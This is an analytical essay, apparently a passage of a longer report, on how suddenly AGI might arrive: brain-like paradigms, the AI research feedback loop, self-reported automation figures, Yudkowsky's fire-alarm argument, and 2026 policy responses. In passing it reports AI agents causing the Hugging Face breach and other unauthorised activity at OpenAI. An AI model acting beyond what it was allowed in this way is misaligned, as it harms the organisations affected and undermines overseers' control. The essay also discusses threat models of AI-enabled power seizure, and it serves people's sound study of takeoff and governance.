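| 4 | 24 times | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | 560 times | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |

If Byrnes is right about the starting point, computing power is not an obstacle in any row. His largest total is 38 times what GPT-4 used, or a little over two years of growth at the recent pace. From the larger starting point, only the bottom figure exceeds the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thinks will be feasible by 2030. These rates are guesses based on a board game, but they suggest that computing power would delay progress for years only if the first version was inefficient and also improved slowly.

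If the first version were inefficient and needed a training run the size of GPT-4's, the developer would probably be a big company with a large data centre rather than a few people with ten chips. The commenter expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The AI might still become superhuman in less than two years, but it wouldn't be obscure.

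Developers might also make early versions useful by adding imitation. The commenter notes that Go programs that partly copied human players weren't much worse than good humans, and that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, just as Alice would understand less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said. The commenter answers that language models learn general skills from the programs they train on, and that people learn from examples too. Nobody can test this on a method that doesn't exist, but developers would have strong reasons to try adding imitation, and any success would make progress more gradual.

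Another objection is that AI already attracts enormous investment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a sudden takeoff, had expected AI to have little economic effect beforehand. The commenter thinks the investment boom was about twice as likely under the gradual view as under the sudden one. That would lower a 50% confidence in the sudden view to 33%, but a 90% confidence only to 82%. The boom is even weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects cheap and widespread language models to exist before the new method takes off.

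The commenter gives only a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than about 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, a much narrower event than the one Byrnes describes. The commenter puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research and 20% at any time before extreme superintelligence.

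### What the language models of 2026 change

The essay's claim that language models can't reach AGI looks weaker than it did in 2025, because they can now manage much longer tasks. But they still fail Byrnes's test by a wide margin, as the AI-run shop and café show, and they still don't learn on the job. His premise hasn't been refuted, but it gets harder to defend as models do more tasks without the ability he says AGI requires.

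If language models reach AGI first, a better method would arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal. Byrnes thinks it would overwhelm whatever came before it, but it could no longer surprise people in the way he describes.

Better language models could also make the new method's rise more sudden. The method won't get much attention or money until it can do something language models can't, and they can now do far more than they used to. The method would therefore be closer to superintelligence by the time people noticed it.

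Language models might also help find the new paradigm. In 2025 Byrnes compared them to search engines and programming software, useful tools that wouldn't become independent researchers. That comparison is harder to defend now that language models can produce new mathematics. If they shortened the search, the new paradigm could arrive earlier than his estimate of 5 to 25 years, and the companies with the best models and the most chips would be most likely to find it.

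A reasonable guess is that there is a 40% chance that AGI needs a method language models lack, and a 25% chance that such a method would go from unnoticed to superhuman within two years, which gives a combined chance of 10%. The 25% is far above the rate at which other technologies have jumped, because the brain proves that a better method exists and the data centres to run it on are already there. It would be even higher with good evidence that the first version would be cheap. Byrnes estimates that it would be, but he bases this largely on his own views about which computations the brain performs, and nobody has yet built anything that could confirm them.

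## Could AI that does AI research cause a sudden jump?

AI that does AI research is the most plausible route to a sudden jump because it requires neither an AI winter nor a new paradigm. For the jump to happen, AI has to get better at research faster than further improvements get harder to find. In 2026 AI is clearly speeding up its own development, but probably not yet by enough to sustain the acceleration without adding ever more chips and people.

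### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good described the research feedback loop in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

An intelligence explosion isn't certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not happen if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop runs short of something AI can't supply. Even if a machine were better than any person at designing its successor, each successor could be harder to design than the last.

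Nick Bostrom allowed for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Suppose effort is 100 and difficulty is 10, so AI improves by 10 units a year. Better AI then does some of the research, and effort rises to 400. If difficulty has risen to 20, AI now improves by 20 units a year. If it has risen to 80, AI improves by only 5. People disagree about whether effort or difficulty would rise faster, and the formula can't settle this because nobody knows how to measure either one.

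### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Economists have replaced Bostrom's two quantities with one that can be estimated, the return to research. This is the number of times software efficiency (the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do) doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built their 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, around this number. If AI does all the research and nobody adds chips, progress accelerates when the return is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

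Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last one did:

research needed, compared with the last doubling = 2^(1 ÷ return)

With a return of 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research. Twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 1.78 ÷ 2, or 89%, of the time. With a return of 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 135% of the time. If the first doubling takes six months, the series run like this:

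| Doubling of software efficiency | Return of 1.2 | Return of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 3rd | 4.8 months | 10.9 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 14.6 months |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 19.7 months |
| All of the first ten | 3 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. At a steady six months each, they would take five years, and a return of 1.2 shortens that by only two years. Progress reaches twice its initial speed only after six doublings, a 64-fold improvement. A return slightly above 1 therefore accelerates progress but doesn't cause a very sudden jump.

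If the column for 1.2 continued forever, it would fit infinitely many doublings into 55 months, which is impossible. Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this kind of growth requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink rapidly towards zero. But a company has to design, train and deploy each model before it can help build the next. If each generation takes at least a month, growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if each generation improved by a bigger factor than the last, but it would never become infinite.

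### How high the return is

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by 22 researchers, gives the most prominent recent estimate. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Those who work for companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper cites historical studies of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of the return between about 1.2 and 1.9, as 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. If AI did all the research and returns like these held up, AI could be progressing ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

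The top and bottom of that range have very different consequences. Starting again from a six-month doubling:

| Return | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.1 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.6 years | 130-fold |

The top of the range therefore gives a time close to the year and a half. At the bottom of the range, software would have to become a million times as efficient, and it might reach its physical or mathematical limits first. Both times would be shorter if progress started faster, as it probably would at a company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers.

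In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) accounted for both the faster start and the limits. They let the return vary from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. Their range for the return includes values at which the loop would fade, so the 60% partly depends on their judgement about how large the initial speed-up would be.

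The historical studies also have a weakness that calculation can't fix. They measure what happened when companies added human researchers while computers were also improving. Growth from a few thousand researchers to ten thousand is a poor guide to what happens when several million copies of the same AI join them, because those copies may all have the same ideas.

### Whether experiments need more chips

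AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of products, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million new AI researchers wouldn't achieve much if they spent most of their time waiting for the same chips to run their experiments.

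A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

research done = AI labour^a × computing power for experiments^(1 − a)

Here a is the weight on labour, a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5 and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the AI workforce increases research output by only 41%. That halves the effective return, from 1.2 to 0.6, and the loop fades. For the acceleration to continue, a has to be above 0.83 if the return is 1.2, or above 0.53 if it is 1.9.

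Better software can keep the loop from stalling, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. This requires that researchers can test ideas on small models and then apply them to large ones. If they have to test each idea on a model nearly as big as the best existing one, the loop still stalls, because the best models keep growing and each test needs more computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked at how companies divided their money between researchers and chips as the prices of the two changed. If companies readily swap one for the other, a shortage of chips is less serious. The results were inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as models do.

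Another 2025 study, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives some support to people who expect a bottleneck. Improvements in the early stage of training have made large models about 2.5 times as efficient each year but small ones only 1.5 times. If many of the best ideas work only at large scale, small experiments would miss them, and progress would slow once chips ran short.

The loop can also stall when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's computing power to zero, the run will still need half as much as before, and the gains will stop there. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI will be better at improving things that are easy to test. To outside observers, the start of a spurt would look just like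 the start of an intelligence explosion.

People are also a bottleneck for now. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals and checked the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the slow step at Anthropic is now human review of the code Claude writes.

### How much AI research AI does now

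Most of the evidence comes from AI companies measuring themselves. The most detailed example, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, rates the company's research on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to AI working with no human involved. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The figure was 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude didn't reach the top level in any of the work measured.

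These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% of work that Claude leads also may not account for 26% of the progress. If that work took no human time, and everything else took as long as before, the same staff would get through 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much work. The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervising Claude takes time.

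*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June account of how Claude contributes to its research, makes two other claims. It says the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as before. It also says that when Claude's research decisions were compared with those of Anthropic's human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from half the time for models from 2025. The second result matters more if it holds up, because sceptics often say AI lacks judgement about what to try next.

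Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times as much code implies researchers are more than twice as productive, though not necessarily eight times, whichever of several standard economic models he uses. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful, and says that others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work about four times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that the speed-up is about 1.55 times, and suspects that the best-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

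OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim is also self-reported. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

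Independent tests are rare. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two research papers that hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they are consistent with AI being better at carrying out research than at deciding what the research shows.

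The overall pace of progress is the best test of how much AI speeds up AI development, because every bottleneck affects it. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Together with the outside estimates of how much AI helps its staff, this suggests that the current speedup is between slight and twofold.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether a speed-up of this size is enough for progress to keep accelerating if people and chips stop increasing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

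return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

Epoch AI's index combines many tests. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year, so the calculation uses a return of 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index. To keep the loop going, those points have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

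They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think four times is very likely too high, so even this generous estimate is below the gain the loop would need.

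The verdict depends on the return as well as the speed-up. Their condition can be turned round to show what return would be needed for each estimate:

| Speed-up since early 2025 | Where it comes from | Gain per point | Return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff, about themselves | 9% | 1.8 |
| 2 times | Kwa's minimum, from Anthropic's own count of code | 4% | 3.6 |
| 1.55 times | Redwood Research's outside guess | 3% | 5.6 |

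The loop would already sustain itself only if the staff's own estimate were right and the return were near the top of the 22 researchers' range. In addition, the speed-ups in the table are for human work. Total research output rises by less because it also depends on chips.

The table averages over the whole period, though, and AI gave researchers little help for much of it. If a twofold speed-up had come entirely from the last four points, each would have increased the speed by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself.

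The pace of AI progress may not show whether it has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback loop with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. Early in an epidemic there are few cases even when the answer is yes, and AI progress could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as heavy spending on chips, without being self-amplifying.

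### How much the loop shortens takeoff

The AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast from 2025, which accompanied *AI 2027*, shows what a strong loop would do. For each stage the forecasters guessed how long the best human researchers would need without help from AI, and how many times faster AI would make the work. The last column below applies a formula that assumes the speed-up grows at a steady percentage rate as the stage advances:

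time taken = years for people alone × (1 ÷ starting speed-up − 1 ÷ final speed-up) ÷ ln(final ÷ starting)

| From | To | People alone | Speed-up | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that codes better than anyone | AI that does research better than anyone | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 5 months |
| AI that does research better than anyone | AI far beyond any human researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
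| AI far beyond any human researcher | superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The last two stages in the forecast roughly correspond to the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The forecast has them taking 114 years with people alone and about six months with the loop. The estimates for people alone are little more than guesses, and the forecasters' own range for the final stage ran from a few years to more than a thousand.

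The speed-ups matter more than the years. If a shortage of chips for experiments held the speed-up at 25 times, the 114 years would take four and a half years instead of six months. At ten times, they would take more than eleven. By the definition of takeoff used here, four and a half years would be neither sudden nor gradual, and more than eleven would be fairly gradual, even though the AI and its abilities would be the same in every case. How sudden takeoff would be therefore depends largely on who is right in the dispute over experiments.

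The group's newer model is slower. In December 2025 its median dates for an automated coder and for superintelligence were 38 months apart, compared with about ten months for all three stages above. (The distance between two medians isn't quite the median length of takeoff, but it is a fair indication.)

Other forecasts vary as widely. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who signed the 22-author paper, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Progress since then has mostly been faster than the superforecasters predicted and usually a little slower than company leaders predicted. The two questions also differ, because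 an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

If present methods get as far as automating AI research, a reasonable guess is a 50% chance that the return stays above 1 once experiments have to compete for chips. If it does, there is perhaps a 50% chance that it is high enough to take AI from human level to well beyond it within a year. The chance of a sudden takeoff by this route is then about 25%. This is lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60% mainly because three years of ordinary progress compressed into one year might not be enough for superintelligence.

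### What people would see beforehand

A jump caused by the loop would probably come after a period of obvious growth in AI use and spending. An AI that can do most of an AI researcher's job can also do a lot of other programming, and companies have a strong reason to sell it because they need the money for chips. The loop also starts inside some of the most closely watched companies in the world, whereas in the brain-like scenario a handful of researchers could reach superintelligence with a few weeks of computing.

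The growth is already visible at Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies reported these figures themselves, but their revenue has also grown enormously, and revenue is harder to exaggerate than research productivity.

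The share of research that AI handles gives earlier warning than the speed of progress does. Suppose again that tasks handled by AI take no human time and that nothing else is scarce:

| Share of research handled by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% hardly changes the pace of progress, but raising it from 90% to 99% makes progress ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes at the end, if there are enough chips. An official who waits for a tenfold speedup won't see it until AI does nearly all the work, but she could see AI's share rising long before then. How much warning she gets depends on how fast that share rises, and at Anthropic it rose by 25 percentage points in five months.

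Some of the signs could disappear at the critical time. The 22-author paper estimates that a leading company's existing chips could already run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, if AI reached their level and cost about as much to run as today's best models. The company could take chips away from its customers instead of building anything new, and keep its best model for its own use. Customers would notice tighter usage limits and higher prices, but both have been common in 2026 for ordinary commercial reasons.

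The wider economy might also change little for longer than the spending suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all the work people do. The loop in which AI improves AI requires only the abilities that help to build better AI. Research could therefore speed up sharply at a few companies while AI was still bad at other work, such as running a café.

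## How much time would society have to respond?

If AGI arrived suddenly, governments would probably have time to use their existing powers but not to create new ones. A sudden takeoff, as defined here, lasts months at most. New laws usually take a year or more, and the largest has taken more than six years. AI companies can move faster, and in 2026 they reacted to some incidents within days.

### How long institutions take

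The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Companies' duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin the same month, but an amending law postponed most of them to December 2027.

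American states have moved faster. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most advanced models. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 in some cases. California's law took effect only three months after the governor signed it, but he had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

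| What happened | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents | 13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 7 days |
| The Australian government received a report of access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 84 days |
| RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | June 2025 | January 2027 | about 19 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
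| EU AI Act, from proposal to high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

Legislatures can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed a $2 trillion relief package within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency over Covid. But by then almost everybody agreed that there was an emergency, and people may not agree that AGI is one until it is too late.

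### Four lengths of warning

A response has three stages, and each of them uses up some of the warning:

time to spare = warning − time to notice − time to decide − time to carry out

Suppose officials take 84 days to learn of the first clear sign, as in the Medicare case. If they need a new law, Congress takes a year to pass it and companies get 18 months to comply, for a total of about 33 months. If officials already have the power to halt a model, they might decide and act within two weeks. The last column assumes they also learn of the sign within a week.

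| Warning | How it might arise | New law needed | Power exists, 84 days to notice | Power exists, a week to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | one training run takes a new method past human level | 32 months late | 10 weeks late | 1 week to spare |
| 6 months | a strong research feedback loop | 27 months late | 12 weeks to spare | 5 months to spare |
| 2 years | a weaker loop, or a slower new method | 9 months late | 21 months to spare | 23 months to spare |
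| 10 years | gradual progress | 7 years to spare | nearly 10 years to spare | nearly 10 years to spare |

With two years' warning, the new law comes too late even though Congress acts fairly quickly. With six months or less, much depends on how quickly officials notice, which requires reporting rules that are already in place. Even with time to spare, halting a model may not solve the problem, because working out what to do next could take much longer than the halt lasts.

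### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that people won't get a warning they all recognise. He begins with an experiment, published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while the room began to fill with smoke. In follow-up versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Five out of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

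If three students each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would respond in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only 38% of groups responded, so the students must have been influencing each other. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, and they all see calm faces.

A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yudkowsky can't remember an alarm that turned out to be for a real fire. He expects plenty of evidence that artificial general intelligence is close, but no equivalent of the alarm. People can always dispute what an advance shows by saying that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, as many did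 when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

His historical examples are experts who were very close to a breakthrough. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work couldn't foresee these breakthroughs, outsiders had even less chance of doing so.

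These examples show that leading experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky picked them for being wrong. In the nuclear case, the US government also began to act before physicists agreed that a bomb was possible, though slowly at first. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about uranium bombs in August 1939, and by October the government had set up a committee to look into them.

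Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose famous members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80 or 90% on a test of common sense in understanding pronouns, when the best systems scored 50 to 60%. Within months, a new system scored about 70%. He concluded that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

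### What the incidents of 2026 set off

The essay claims that no sign will ever get everyone to agree that AGI is ten, five or two years away, and that people who wait for such a sign will act too late, if they act at all.

The first claim has held up well. Yudkowsky predicted that sceptics would still be pointing out that AI couldn't hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do this, but well-informed forecasts still range from 2027 to the 2050s.

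The prediction that people would wait has been less accurate. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, says the essay was wrong in at least one key respect, because ChatGPT gave people who hadn't been following AI a sense of where it was heading, and strong policies became easier to propose. The post compares this with forecasts early in the Covid pandemic, which didn't account for people choosing to stay home once hospitals filled up. A commenter calls the mistake "sleepwalk bias", the habit of assuming that other people won't react to a danger they can see.

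AI companies did react in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another incident, it paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, and Dario Amodei argued for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 29 September, 11 weeks after the Hugging Face breach, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

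None of this required agreement about when AGI will arrive, because the companies were mostly responding to things their own systems had already done. Warnings can therefore lead to action without a clear signal that AGI is near, at least when AI visibly goes wrong before it becomes too capable to stop.

But the response was weaker than that list suggests. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident that led to the pause, and announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards, said they hadn't verified the company's fixes. Since July OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a broad review that began after the Hugging Face breach. Without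 that review, some of them might have heard much later.

Shelving a model's public release doesn't necessarily slow research. The company can still let its own staff use the model, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research depends on what staff can use.

The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. Yudkowsky would probably expect little from it. He thinks an institution that ignores an obvious danger is unlikely to become competent after the next scare, because one that could respond well would already have begun to respond.

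The events of 2026 show that a company can stop quickly when its own systems alarm it, but not that anyone else could make it stop or that it would stay stopped while its rivals carried on. Responding to a sudden takeoff would probably require both.

### From promises to rules

Since October the US government has moved quickly by its own standards. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force had adopted a charter by 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). But its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in superintelligence, and Trump rejects slowing down.

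CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the task force and the companies set on 3 December for carrying out the accord. Each company is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If they meet these deadlines, the basic controls will exist four months after the signing. That is much faster than the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act, but no faster than California's law, and the companies write the standards themselves.

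Voters have pushed in the same direction. In an exit poll at the November midterms, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence. The Democrats won both houses, but Trump remains president, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

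More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what caused an AI failure and advise Congress. This could shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do.

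Three proposed federal laws would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government's AI testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research.

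The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If a model had a 16-hour time horizon on the day the law passed, the best models 18 months later would look like this:

| Horizon doubles every | Horizon when the measures start |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 95 hours, or over two working weeks |
| 4 months | 360 hours, or over two working months |
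| 2 months | 8,200 hours, or about four working years |

Anthropic's recent measurements of its own models imply the two-month pace, which few people would expect to last for 18 months. But even at the four-month pace, the regulator would start out regulating systems very different from those Congress had debated. The emergency power is therefore the most valuable part of the bill if AGI comes soon.

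GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which rules written too soon may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law deals with this by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. This works well if lawmakers have several years to use the evidence. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. If the shortest forecasts are right, AGI could arrive before the first of those audits.

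### A century of change in ten years

Most of the delays above matter because AI itself is improving, but everything else could soon change faster too, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The paper predicts that once AI can replace human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

They reason from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The amount of AI work grows about 25-fold, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Suppose AI does 1% as much research as people do, and both rates continue:

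| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 |

In the first year, AI adds about a quarter to human research effort, which many people might not notice. A year later, it does most of the research. These figures measure effort, and progress would rise much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, to speed up less.

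To show what such rapid progress would be like for decision-makers, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. After the real crisis, Robert Kennedy wrote that if the administration had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

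If a century of technological change happened in a decade, people wouldn't think any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the usual speed, 16 years of technological change would happen in the 19 months between the RAISE Act's passage and its taking effect, and 66 years of change would happen in the EU AI Act's six years and seven months.

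An obvious reply is that people could leave these problems to superintelligent AI, provided it did what they wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. There isn't much point in searching by hand for new drugs that AI will soon find faster, and they would mostly leave nanotechnology until later. They give several reasons why other work can't wait:

- Some dangers come first. A small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that might have helped to remove it.
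- Some work takes years however clever the advisers are. Countries have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn the subject, and elected leaders serve fixed terms.
- Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.
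- Early rules tend to last. The last major treaty on outer space has stood for almost 60 years, and they expect important new agreements by about 2027.

They also want governments to remove obstacles to their own use of AI, such as slow purchasing rules. If a regulator has to wait a year for permission to use a model that the companies it regulates use every day, it will quickly fall behind.

The strength of this argument depends on AI replacing human researchers across most of science, which is a much bigger step than speeding up work inside a few AI companies. But there would be reason to start early even if change were much slower than a century's worth in a decade. At just twice the normal pace, the world would go through twenty years' worth of change during a ten-year treaty negotiation.

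### If AGI needs very little computing power

Nearly all of these laws are based on the assumption that only a few rich companies can build the most advanced AI. Steven Byrnes expects a new brain-like method to go from obscure to superhuman in zero to two years, and thinks regulation would then hardly help. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that once the method was known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train a superintelligence, so governments would gain only a little by monitoring every large data centre.

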